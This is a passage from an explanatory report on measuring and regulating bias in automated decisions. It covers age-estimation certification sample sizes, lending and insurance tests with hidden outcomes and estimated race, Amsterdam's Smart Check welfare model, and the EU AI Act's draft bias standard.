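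For reduced samples, testers must also report a lower confidence bound for each group, which is the lowest accuracy that remains plausible given the results. They compare it with any minimum set by a local regulator. If a group's bound is below the minimum, they flag it, and the provider must either plan a fix or accept a certificate with a narrower scope. Narrowing the scope makes sense for a type of camera or lighting, but would be no use for a skin tone, because people of every skin tone use self-checkouts.

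Auditors must declare any disparities between groups in their report and in the schedule attached to the certificate, but certification sets no maximum disparity. A product with a large disparity could therefore be certified where no regulator has set a minimum for each group. Suppose a provider tests 300 people in each of three skin-tone groups, and the software is right for 99% of people in two groups and 91% in the third. Its overall accuracy is 96.3%, and the lower bound for all 900 people is also above 95%. ACCS 1:2025 leaves unclear whether the 95% threshold applies to everyone together. If it does, the product could be certified as Highly Effective.

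The Effective level is also inconsistent. It is 90% everywhere except in an example of an acceptance rule, which refers to "Effective (95%)" and requires a lower bound of at least 95%. With 300 test subjects, an auditor who required a lower bound of 90% would accept up to 21 errors, while one who followed the example would accept only eight.

### Why 50 people are not enough

The reduced samples are too small to show that a group meets the accuracy figure for its level. If software has a true accuracy of p, the chance that it makes no errors on n people is pⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower bound after a perfect test is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

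lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 people, this is 94.2%, so a product could be right about all 50 and still not show 95% accuracy. Showing 95% takes at least 59 people, and every other required accuracy level also has a minimum number of people.

| Level | Accuracy to show | People per group in the reduced sample | Lower bound with no errors | Smallest sample that can show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
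| Basic | 80% | 10 | 74.1% | 14 |
| Effective | 90% | 25 | 88.7% | 29 |
| Highly Effective | 95% | 50 | 94.2% | 59 |
| Strict | 99% | 100 | 97.0% | 299 |

If a regulator set a 95% minimum and a provider tested 50 people per group, the testers would have to flag every group, even those with perfect results. The flags then wouldn't show which groups the software serves badly. A regulator could avoid this by setting a lower minimum. A test of 50 people can demonstrate 90% accuracy for a group if the software makes at most one error.

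The numbers in the last column are enough only if the software makes no errors. A product with a true accuracy of 97% would have a 17% chance of checking 59 people without an error. Even with 300 people in a group, it would have about a 45% chance of showing at least 95% accuracy. At a true accuracy of 98%, that chance rises to about 85%, but if there are six groups, such as women and men in three skin tones, the chance that all six pass is below 40%. A regulator that wants to check many groups needs larger samples, or it will often flag good products.

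ACCS 1:2025 offers a possible way around this by allowing testers to use statistical models that "borrow strength" across groups. Good results in one group then raise the estimate for another, so such a model might produce a lower bound above 95% from 50 people. But that result would depend partly on the assumption that the software works about equally well for everyone, which is what the test is supposed to check.

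### Girls, boys and the challenge age

Hanaoka and colleagues report how often algorithms judged 14- to 17-year-olds in immigration office photos to be 25 or older. The table applies two possible rules to six of the algorithms, using results available by August 2025. One rule limits the gap in error rates between girls and boys to 3 percentage points. The other is a group minimum, which requires the software to stop at least 90% of girls and at least 90% of boys.

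| Algorithm | Boys accepted | Girls accepted | Gap (points) | Higher ÷ lower | 3-point limit | 90% group minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia-002 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.7 | 4.5 | meets | meets |
| Incode-000 | 0.6% | 3.3% | 2.7 | 5.5 | meets | meets |
| Daon-000 | 9.4% | 6.7% | 2.7 | 1.4 | meets | meets |
| Jumio-000 | 2.1% | 8.8% | 6.7 | 4.2 | fails | meets |
| Hzailu-001 | 34.1% | 36.1% | 2.0 | 1.1 | meets | fails |
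| Dermalog-002 | 3.4% | 16.7% | 13.3 | 4.9 | fails | fails |

Most of the algorithms in the evaluation accepted girls more often than boys, though Daon's did the opposite. The Hzailu algorithm had nearly equal rates but accepted more than a third of the children, so only the group minimum rules it out. Jumio's meets the minimum, although it accepted girls about four times as often as boys.

A shop could bring Jumio's algorithm within the 3-point limit by raising the challenge age to 28. The error rates then fall to 0.9% for boys and 2.6% for girls, but more adults have to show ID. A certificate based on one challenge age is therefore weak evidence of how the product performs at another.

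Accuracy depends on region of birth, age and image quality as well as sex, and Hanaoka and colleagues found no algorithm that was best in every case. Some of these differences are shrinking. By May 2026, Innovatrics had reduced its average error for East African women and men to less than 3.5 years, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

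In the same update, an algorithm from Entrust had a false negative rate of 6.0% for women and 12.8% for men, meaning it wrongly judged them to be below the age cutoff. Both rates were among the lowest in the evaluation, but the rate for men was about twice the rate for women. Software that tends to overestimate female ages would cause this kind of gap as well as the more common one among children, because it would spare more women an ID check and wrongly let more girls through.

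### Choosing between a minimum and a gap limit

For false positives, a group minimum seems the better rule, as it did for false matches at login. A 15-year-old girl gains nothing from software that is equally bad at stopping boys, and providers can't meet a minimum by making the software worse for everyone else. Testing a minimum also takes roughly half as many people per group for the same margin, because each group's result is compared with a fixed number instead of another uncertain estimate.

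The case for a gap limit is stronger for false negatives. Suppose a rule requires software to accept at least 90% of adults over the challenge age in every group. A product that wrongly stops 1% of these adults who are White and 9% who are Black complies, even though the Black customers have to prove their age nine times as often. One ID check is a small burden, but a customer may face it on every shopping trip and see that others do not. Allen and colleagues also read the Equality Act 2010 as forbidding age checks that produce different outcomes by race or sex. On that reading, a product could meet the minimum for every group and still be unlawful.

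A regulator could set a minimum share of children that the software must stop in each group and also limit the gap between groups in how often adults have to show ID. It should apply that limit to the whole process, not just the face estimate. Age Check Certification Scheme certificates can cover a single component, and an adult whom the software wrongly stops may then fail the next step for lack of a passport or driving license. Allen and colleagues suggested testing all the steps together for accuracy. Doing this for each group would show how many adults in each group can't buy the product at all.

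## Insurance, credit and welfare decisions with hidden outcomes

A lender can't find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, whereas a tester of age-checking software can find out everyone's true age. In most kinds of lending, the lender doesn't know applicants' race either. Regulators of credit and insurance have therefore mostly compared approvals and prices between groups rather than error rates.

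### The missing part of the table

In lending, the true positive rate is the share of applicants who get a loan, among those who would repay it. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, repaid | 630 | 360 |
| Approved, defaulted | 70 | 40 |
| Refused | 300 | 600 |
| Approval rate | 70% | 40% |
| Precision (share of approved borrowers who repaid) | 90% | 90% |
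| True positive rate if no refused applicant would have repaid | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True positive rate if every refused applicant would have repaid | 0.68 | 0.38 |

The lender can calculate its approval rates and precision, but the gap in true positive rates could be anything from 62 points in group A's favor to 32 points in group B's. Looking only at approved borrowers doesn't help, because every approved borrower who repays is a true positive, so the rate is 1 for both groups however the lender treats them.

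*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) describes a broader version of the problem, in which measures such as equal opportunity often cannot be calculated because the true outcomes are still unknown when a model scores new cases. For many models the outcomes become known later, but a lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan.

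### Recovering the missing outcomes

The most direct remedy is to lend to a random sample of the applicants the model refuses. Suppose the lender approves a tenth of them, and 18 of the 30 in group A and 42 of the 60 in group B repay. This suggests that about 180 of the 300 refused applicants in group A and 420 of the 600 in group B would have repaid. The estimated true positive rates are then 630/810, or 0.78, for group A and 360/780, or 0.46, for group B. The gap is 32 points, with 95% confidence bounds of about 25 and 38.

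Of the 90 random borrowers, 30 default. If each default costs the lender $5,000 and each repaid loan earns it $1,000, the test loses $90,000. Halving the width of the confidence range would take about four times as many loans. Defaulting also damages the borrowers' credit records. The method needs few assumptions, but the lottery has to include everyone the model refuses, since a lender that leaves out its riskiest applicants learns nothing about them. The lender must also wait until the loans are repaid or default, and may have replaced the model by then.

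A cheaper way to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid is to use outside credit records, because some of them borrow from another lender and credit bureaus record whether they repay. Hardt and colleagues' lending example used data of this kind. But the other lenders also chose whom to approve, so their borrowers may differ from the applicants who got no loan. Suppose 200 of the 600 refused applicants in group B find a loan elsewhere and 160 of them repay. If the other 400 would have repaid at the same 80% rate, group B's true positive rate is 0.43. If only half of them would have repaid, it is 0.50. The records don't show which is right, and the difference is larger than a 5-point tolerance. Loan terms matter too, because someone who defaults at 30% interest might have repaid at 10%.

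A lender can also calculate bounds without any new outcomes by choosing a plausible range for the repayment rate among the people it refused. Assuming that they would have repaid no more often than the people it approved barely helps here, because it raises the lowest possible true positive rates only to 0.70 for group A and 0.40 for group B. If data from old loans justify a narrower range of 50% to 80% in both groups, group A's true positive rate is between 0.72 and 0.81 and group B's is between 0.43 and 0.55. The gap must then be at least 18 points, so a regulator with a 10-point tolerance could act without knowing its exact size. If the true gap were close to 10 points, bounds this wide could not show whether it exceeded the tolerance.

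### Estimating race from a name and an address

US rules generally forbid lenders to ask applicants about race, with an exception for home mortgages. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees consumer lenders, has therefore estimated it. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) explains the method, known as Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It starts with census figures on the race of people with each surname (73% of Smiths, for example, are White), then adjusts them for where the applicant lives:

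probability of a race, given surname and address ∝ share of people with the surname who are of that race × share of that race's adults who live in the neighborhood

Suppose 70% of people with an applicant's surname are White and 30% are Black. The applicant's neighborhood is home to 1 in every 100,000 White adults in the country and 5 in every 100,000 Black adults. Multiplying each surname share by the matching neighborhood rate gives 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for White and 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 for Black, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 1.5/(0.7 + 1.5), or 68%. This assumes that surname and neighborhood are unrelated among people of the same race.

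The CFPB checked the method on 190,435 mortgage applications from people who had reported their race, after dropping 12% of its original sample, almost all because the surname was not on the census list. In 95% of random pairings of a Black applicant with an applicant of another race, the Black applicant had the higher estimated probability of being Black. The method was close to useless for Native Americans, with a correlation of only 0.06 between estimated and reported race. It also put the Black share of applicants at 7.5%, when the reported share was 6.2%, probably in part because mortgage applicants are more often White than the general population.

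Some analysts turn the probabilities into labels, for instance by counting applicants as Hispanic if their probability of being Hispanic is at least 80%. In the CFPB's sample, that rule counted 8,314 applicants as Hispanic, 25% fewer than the 11,073 who had reported being Hispanic. The CFPB used the probabilities themselves for this reason, but that does not remove the bias from a measured gap.

### One set of approvals, three different gaps

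*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) compares several ways of calculating an approval gap from estimated race. To see how much the results can differ, suppose equal numbers of applicants come from two neighborhoods. Everyone in the first has an 80% probability of being White and a 20% probability of being Black, and these probabilities are reversed in the second. The lender approves 76% of applicants from the first neighborhood and 64% from the second.

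| Method | White approval rate | Black approval rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting: count each person partly in each group | 73.6% | 66.4% | 7.2 |
| Classification: put each person in the likelier group | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| Regression: fit a line and extend it to probabilities of 0 and 1 | 80% | 60% | 20 |

Which gap is right depends on why approvals differ, and two different lending practices can produce the same approval data. If the lender approves 80% of White applicants and 60% of Black applicants in each neighborhood, the regression is right and weighting misses nearly two-thirds of the gap. If the lender bases approvals only on neighborhood, weighting is right and the regression almost triples the gap.

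Fisher and colleagues prefer regression to weighting, which assumes that race is unrelated to approval among people with the same name and address. They consider this assumption unsound for most lending because income and wealth also differ by race. To keep neighborhood effects from distorting the regression, they suggest estimating race from the surname alone, although this makes the results noisier. In a partly simulated test on 2023 mortgage data from Los Angeles, their approach cut the typical error in the ratio of Black to White approval rates from 10.6 percentage points to 2.2. They also cite a study of small-business loans in which weighting by name and address gave a racial gap of 1.4 points, compared with 2.3 points when the researchers estimated race from images.

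The choice of method can matter as much as the tolerance. If the regression's assumption holds in the example, a lender with a true gap of 13 points would satisfy a rule that capped the weighted gap at 5 points. The same distortion would affect a gap in true positive rates, on top of the uncertainty about refused applicants.

### Colorado's draft test for life insurers

Colorado's insurance regulator drafted a test that relied on estimated race and did not need true outcomes. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources* would have covered life insurers that use outside data, such as credit scores, purchasing habits or home ownership, to decide whom to insure and at what price. The regulator released it for comment on September 28, 2023, according to Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance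 Regulation* (2025). Each year an insurer would have had to:

1. Estimate every applicant's race from first name, surname and address, using four categories: Hispanic, Black, Asian Pacific Islander and White.
2. Run a regression of approvals on estimated race. It could adjust for the type and size of policy, age, gender and tobacco use.
3. Do further tests if any group's approval rate differed from the White rate by a statistically significant amount (p below 0.05) and by at least 5 percentage points.
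4. Run a similar regression on the premium per $1,000 of cover, with further tests if a group's difference from White customers was statistically significant and its premium was at least 5% above the average for all policies.

The approval trigger is a difference of 5 percentage points, while the premium trigger is a relative difference of 5%. An insurer that approved 90% of White applicants would reach the approval trigger by approving 85% of another group, though it would still comfortably pass the four-fifths rule. If the average premium is $2 a year per $1,000 of cover, the premium trigger is a difference of 10 cents, or $50 a year on a $500,000 policy.

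The minimum gap size spared large insurers from investigating trivial gaps, but a small insurer with a large gap could still avoid further tests because it had too little data. The draft also called for "dummy variables" for race, which normally means putting each applicant fully inside or outside a group. In the two-neighborhood example, this kind of classification makes a true gap of 20 points appear as 12. With the same shrinkage, a true gap of 8 points would appear as 4.8 and would not trigger further tests.

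An insurer that reached a trigger would then look for the variables responsible by fitting two regressions, one with all its variables and one that also included estimated race. If home ownership predicted approval less strongly in the second regression than in the first, part of its apparent effect came from its link with race. Under the draft, any outside variable whose coefficient differed between the two regressions was "unfairly discriminatory", and the insurer had to take immediate steps to fix the problem.

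This second stage had no tolerance. Adding a variable to a regression almost always changes the other coefficients slightly, so nearly every outside variable would have failed. The comparison did not apply to traditional factors such as medical history, so an insurer whose whole approval gap came from medical history might have had to change its use of credit data because a coefficient had moved in the third decimal place.

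### Why Colorado compared outcomes

The first stage of Colorado's test resembles selection-rate parity, with adjustments for a few factors such as age and smoking. An equal opportunity test would require data on which applicants deserved cover. In life insurance, that depends on when people die. An insurer may not learn this for decades, and it has no reason to track people it turned away. Insurers also charge different prices for different risks, so many of their mistakes are premiums that are too high or too low, which a count of wrong approvals and denials would miss.

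Data on approvals and premiums are available immediately, but a gap between groups may reflect real differences in health, which the first stage did not adjust for. A 5% trigger is therefore reasonable for starting an investigation but a poor basis for a penalty.

Colorado never adopted the draft. The American Council of Life Insurers presented its own version in June 2024. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) excused life insurers from describing their tests in the annual reports due in December 2024 and December 2025, because the state had not yet set a testing standard, but said later reports would have to include them. The regulator dropped that deadline when it reissued the bulletin on June 10, 2026. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the waiver now also covers auto and health insurers, and it ends for each type of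 insurance when Colorado adopts testing rules for that type. Insurers must still follow the state's other rules on governing their use of outside data.

### How US lenders test approvals

American fair-lending tests also compare outcomes. *Modernizing Fair Lending* (Caro, Gillis and Nelson, 2024) argues that the traditional focus on approval rates and interest rates misses other disparities that matter for fair access to credit. Until 2026, the federal rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act included an "effects test", the credit version of disparate impact, which followed much the same steps as in hiring.

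One such test examined the machine-learning model used by Upstart, an online lender. The law firm Relman Colfax led the monitoring team under an agreement with two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center. The monitors found approval gaps between Black and non-Hispanic White applicants that they called "statistically and practically significant", but no quantitative evidence that any variable was a close stand-in for race. Relman Colfax then looked for less discriminatory alternatives and identified a model that would have reduced the disparities for Black applicants and would probably have been viable.

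The parties could not agree on how to decide whether an alternative model performs as well as the existing one. Relman Colfax wanted to account for the uncertainty in performance forecasts. Suppose a lender expects to lose $10 million to defaults with its current model, give or take $300,000, and $10.2 million with a fairer one. The $200,000 difference is within the margin of uncertainty, so the models are comparable under Relman Colfax's approach, but the fairer model is worse if only the best estimates count. The final report left the dispute unresolved, as Relman Colfax acknowledged.

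A rule that requires lenders to use the fairest model of comparable accuracy must therefore also specify how much accuracy they must be willing to give up. That loss is harder to measure when outcomes are missing, because a fairer model will approve some people whom the current one refuses, and the lender has no repayment records for them.

### The end of the federal effects test

In November 2025 the CFPB proposed to remove disparate-impact liability from its credit rules. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The final rule of April 22, 2026 deletes the effects test and states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page. The rule took effect on July 21.

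The CFPB changed its supervision of lenders before it changed the rule. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that by spring the agency had stopped using disparate impact and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. A statistical gap in approvals is at most indirect evidence of intent, so lenders now have less reason to worry if a federal examination finds such a gap.

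The change matters most for credit cards, personal loans and car loans, where the federal effects test no longer applies. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out that mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and that some state laws allow such claims for other credit. Gaps are also easiest to measure in mortgages, the main kind of credit for which lenders record applicants' race. For other credit, analysts usually have to estimate race.

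Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations filed the first in May. One of the four, BLDS, had been part of the team monitoring Upstart. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027, and the dispute will probably reach the Supreme Court. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations filed the second lawsuit on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organizations representing them.

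### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Similarly, a welfare office that looks for incorrect claims investigates the people it flags, but may never learn whether everyone else's claims were correct. Amsterdam spent years trying to build a fair model called Smart Check for this task, and then let outsiders examine it. The nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and its partners published the results in June 2025.

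Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a model that scored each new welfare application on 15 characteristics, none of which was explicitly gender or ethnicity. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them ending in rejection. It trained the model on its own past investigations and admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation. Like arrest records, the labels may have reflected the biases of the people who made them.

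As with reoffending scores, equal opportunity here means equal false positive rates. The city chose a different measure, the false positive share, which is the number of wrongly flagged people in a group divided by the total number of people in that group. The two measures gave very different results for the original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
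| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | 18.5 |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% | 4.0 |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | 18.0 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% | −6.3 |

With a 5-point tolerance, the model would have passed on the city's measure but failed badly on equal opportunity. A group's false positive share equals its false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of its applicants whose applications were in order. These figures imply that this proportion was about 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch applicants. If the city had brought both false positive shares to 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant whose application was in order would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one.

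Amsterdam chose the false positive share to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups. The measure is also practical, because an office can calculate it from the results of its investigations and the size of each group. To calculate a false positive rate, the office would also need to know how many of the people it did not investigate had made mistakes.

The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Even by the city's own measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality. Caseworkers were also biased, but in a different way, wrongly investigating women more often than men and non-Dutch applicants slightly less often than Dutch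 ones.

### Reweighting and the live pilot

To correct the model, Amsterdam changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western applicants in the data are labeled "worth investigating", compared with 40 of 100 Western applicants. If each of the 60 counts as five-sixths of a case and each of the other 40 non-Western applicants counts as one and a quarter, the group's labels balance at 50 and 50. The Western group's labels also balance if each of the 40 labeled "worth investigating" counts as one and a quarter and each of the other 60 as five-sixths. Characteristics that merely indicate nationality then become less useful for predicting the label. Amsterdam's weights followed this pattern, and on the test data they almost eliminated the gap in false positive shares between Western and non-Western applicants.

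Other gaps grew, including the difference between groups in the share of flags that were wrong. The disadvantage also grew for full-time parents, whom the first model had already wrongly flagged more often than other applicants. Lighthouse Reports calls the conflict between measures mathematically guaranteed, which is a slight overstatement. Chouldechova's result rules out only exact equality on all of them, and a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once.

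From June to August 2023, Amsterdam used the reweighted model on all incoming applications, and this time its flags had real consequences. The error gaps returned, but they now disadvantaged different groups. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Investigations increased, but the share that found a problem was barely higher than under the old process.

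Investigations probably rose because the model's training data led it to score ordinary applicants too high. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the cutoff was too low. Raising it would have reduced the number of flags, but the reversal of the nationality gap is harder to explain. Chance may have contributed to some of the differences. If a pilot covered 500 women and 500 men and wrongly flagged 12.2% of the women and 10% of the men, a gap that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

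Amsterdam had been much more careful than some other public bodies. It had consulted experts, run bias tests and sought feedback from people the model would affect. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the Amsterdam pilot, had been proud of it, according to *MIT Technology Review*. In late November 2023, Amsterdam announced that it was shelving the model, Smart Check, which the Dutch Algorithm Register now lists as out of use under the entry *Researchworthiness*.

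## The EU AI Act and its bias standard

Amsterdam chose for itself which kind of fairness Smart Check should aim for. The European Union's 2024 AI Act will require the developers of many such systems to look for bias and reduce it, but lets them choose the measure and the largest gap they will accept. European standards bodies are writing a standard on bias that could narrow this choice, although they seem unlikely to set a numerical limit.

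The Act's main duties on bias apply to "high-risk" systems. These include police face recognition and software for choosing job applicants, scoring credit, pricing life and health insurance, assessing welfare claims and predicting reoffending. The category excludes software that only confirms that people are who they claim to be, so the duties would generally not cover the kind of selfie check for which NIST set its 25% limit.

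### What providers must do about bias

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company or public body that develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts its own name on it. Article 9 of the Act requires the provider to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. The provider must reduce those risks and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before selling the system, the provider must also test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. A maximum gap in true positive rates could be one of these thresholds, but Article 9 does not name any measure or figure.

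Article 10 requires the provider to examine its training and test data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take "appropriate" measures against them. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. A model trained on representative data can still have a higher error rate for one group than for another.

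Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe performance for specific groups "when appropriate".

These articles leave a provider a lot of discretion. Suppose it tests hiring software on 1,000 men, 500 of them qualified, and 1,000 women, 400 of them qualified. The software recommends 400 qualified and 100 unqualified men, and 288 qualified and 72 unqualified women.

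| Measure | Men | Women | Limit the provider might choose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of all decisions that were right) | 80% | 82% | 5-point gap | meets |
| Precision (share of recommended applicants who were qualified) | 80% | 80% | 5-point gap | meets |
| True positive rate | 80% | 72% | 10-point gap | meets |
| True positive rate | 80% | 72% | 5-point gap | fails |
| Selection rate | 50% | 36% | impact ratio of 0.8 | fails (0.72) |

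The software is slightly more accurate for women, even though it rejects 28% of qualified women and only 20% of qualified men. A provider that reported only accuracy for each sex would not reveal this gap.

To make the same comparison by race or religion, a provider needs data that EU privacy law normally restricts. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, sets out when providers may use such data to find and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be good enough. Providers are still better placed than most US lenders, who have to estimate race from names and addresses.

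Two of the privacy safeguards could make bias harder to check. The provider must not give other parties access to the data, which could prevent an independent laboratory from repeating the test. It must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. If the gap later returns, as Amsterdam's did, the provider may need to collect the data again to detect it.

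### When the duties apply

The duties for hiring, credit, welfare and the other listed uses were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the amending regulation postponed them to December 2, 2027. The duties for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, start on August 2, 2028. The European Union attributed the delay to late standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

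A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a hiring tool before December 2, 2027 can keep selling the same model without meeting the duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A provider that redesigned an old model to close a gap between groups could therefore lose its exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed.

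### The presumption of conformity

EU product laws often state general requirements and leave the technical detail to "harmonised standards", which European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, systems that follow it have a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities presume they meet the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence that they don't.

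Following a standard is voluntary. A provider that uses its own method has to persuade the authorities that its measures against bias were "appropriate", and Article 10 offers little guidance on how to do so. Most providers will probably choose the standard, so its contents will matter almost as much as the Act's. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, argue that the Act in effect "outsources many of its difficult normative questions" to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical.

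The presumption applies only to the AI Act. An applicant who sues an employer for discrimination relies on equality law, and the employer can't defeat the claim just by showing that its software meets the standard.

The standards are very late. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the two main European standards bodies, to deliver them by April 2025. It later extended the deadline to August 2025, which they also missed, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. By then only one harmonised standard for the Act was out, and it covers quality management. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, shows that the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI was still developing 35 documents in July 2026, including the one on bias.

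### The draft standard on bias

The draft bias standard is prEN 18283. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards institute DIN, describes its scope as concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias. The standard covers bias in any data used to build or assess a system, and bias from design choices in the model. The description mentions no maximum gap.

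The scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". (A deployer is an organization that uses the system, such as an employer.) On a narrow reading, a gap between groups would count only if the provider or deployer had specified that there should not be one. If a bank specified only that its credit model should minimize losses, a 20-point gap in true positive rates might not be "unwanted". But the scope also refers to the context of the AI Act, which should rule out this reading, because Article 10 covers biases likely to cause illegal discrimination whether or not the provider objects to them.

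A related draft on risk management gives the best indication of how the committee approaches numerical limits. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) would require providers to set "objective criteria for risk acceptability", but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Providers are to consider how likely a harm is, how severe it would be and what the "generally acknowledged state of the art" can achieve. An annex discusses how to set criteria for interference with fundamental rights, but it is only informative, so providers do not have to follow it.

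If the bias standard works the same way, the provider of the hiring software would set and justify its own limit. It might reason that with an 8-point gap, the software rejects 8 more of every 100 qualified women than of every 100 qualified men, that each rejected woman loses a chance at a job but can apply elsewhere, and that rival products have gaps of 5 to 12 points. It could then call a 10-point limit acceptable. The FDA also based its limits for oximeters on what existing devices could achieve, but it published the figures and invited public comment, whereas a provider could set its limit in private.

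The committee reviewed the bias draft at a three-day workshop in January 2026 and aimed to send it to the Commission by June 15, before a public enquiry, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. DIN lists a draft dated November 2026, so the enquiry has probably begun or is about to. During an enquiry, national standards bodies collect comments and vote on the draft. The Greek standards body allowed just under eight weeks for the risk management draft, from May 7 to June 30 (ELOT, *AI Risk Management*, 2026).

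A draft can fail the vote. The quality management draft drew 1,288 comments and failed to get enough support in its enquiry, which closed at the end of January 2026. It came out as a harmonised standard about nine months later. If the bias standard takes as long after an enquiry that ends in early 2027, it will come out that autumn, weeks before the first duties apply. Providers would then have to choose their measures and collect their test data before they knew what the final text required.

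### Standards that list measures without choosing

Existing documents give providers methods for measuring bias but little guidance on which results are acceptable. ISO/IEC's 2021 technical report on bias, which Europe adopted as CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC TR 24027:2023* (2023), describes ways to measure bias at every stage from data collection to use. It does not specify which of the criteria it lists, such as equal opportunity and equalized odds, a provider should use. A provider could use the report to calculate every row in the hiring table and still not know which result should stop the product from going on sale.

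A later document, ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), deals with what to do about bias, and CEN and CENELEC have adopted it too. Davis and Schmidt find that it avoids the disputed questions of what bias is and how best to mitigate it. Neither document is a harmonised standard, so following either does not give a provider a presumption of conformity.

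India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government body, published a voluntary standard for rating the fairness of AI systems in 2023. It has a separate step for setting thresholds, after the bias risk assessment and before the tests. Like Article 9's requirement to define thresholds in advance, this step at least requires someone to specify a number.

### What EU courts consider a large gap

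Article 10 refers to discrimination that EU law prohibits, which includes indirect discrimination, a concept close to disparate impact in the United States. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a "particular disadvantage", unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving a legitimate aim. Claimants often use statistics to show the disadvantage. The EU's Court of Justice has generally looked for a rule that disadvantages considerably more people in one group than in the other, but it has never set a percentage that the difference must reach.

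In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the court considered a British rule that let workers claim unfair dismissal only after two years with the same employer. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition. The court said that these figures did not appear to show that a considerably smaller percentage of women could comply. But it added that a smaller gap could also be evidence of discrimination if it persisted over a long period, and left the decision to the British courts. In 2000 a majority of the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided that the persistent gap was large enough to need justification, but found that the government had justified the rule.

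The British rule would have passed a four-fifths test, with a ratio of 0.89. The judges disagreed about whether the difference was considerable, and a significance test would not have settled that question, because the figures described the national workforce and chance could hardly explain the difference.

*CHEZ* (2015) makes it harder to assume that small gaps are lawful. A Bulgarian company had placed its electricity meters six or seven meters above the ground in a district where most residents were Roma, and much lower elsewhere. The Court of Justice held that a "particular disadvantage" need not be serious or obvious. It also repeated that a neutral rule may be discriminatory if it disadvantages far more people with a protected characteristic than people without it.

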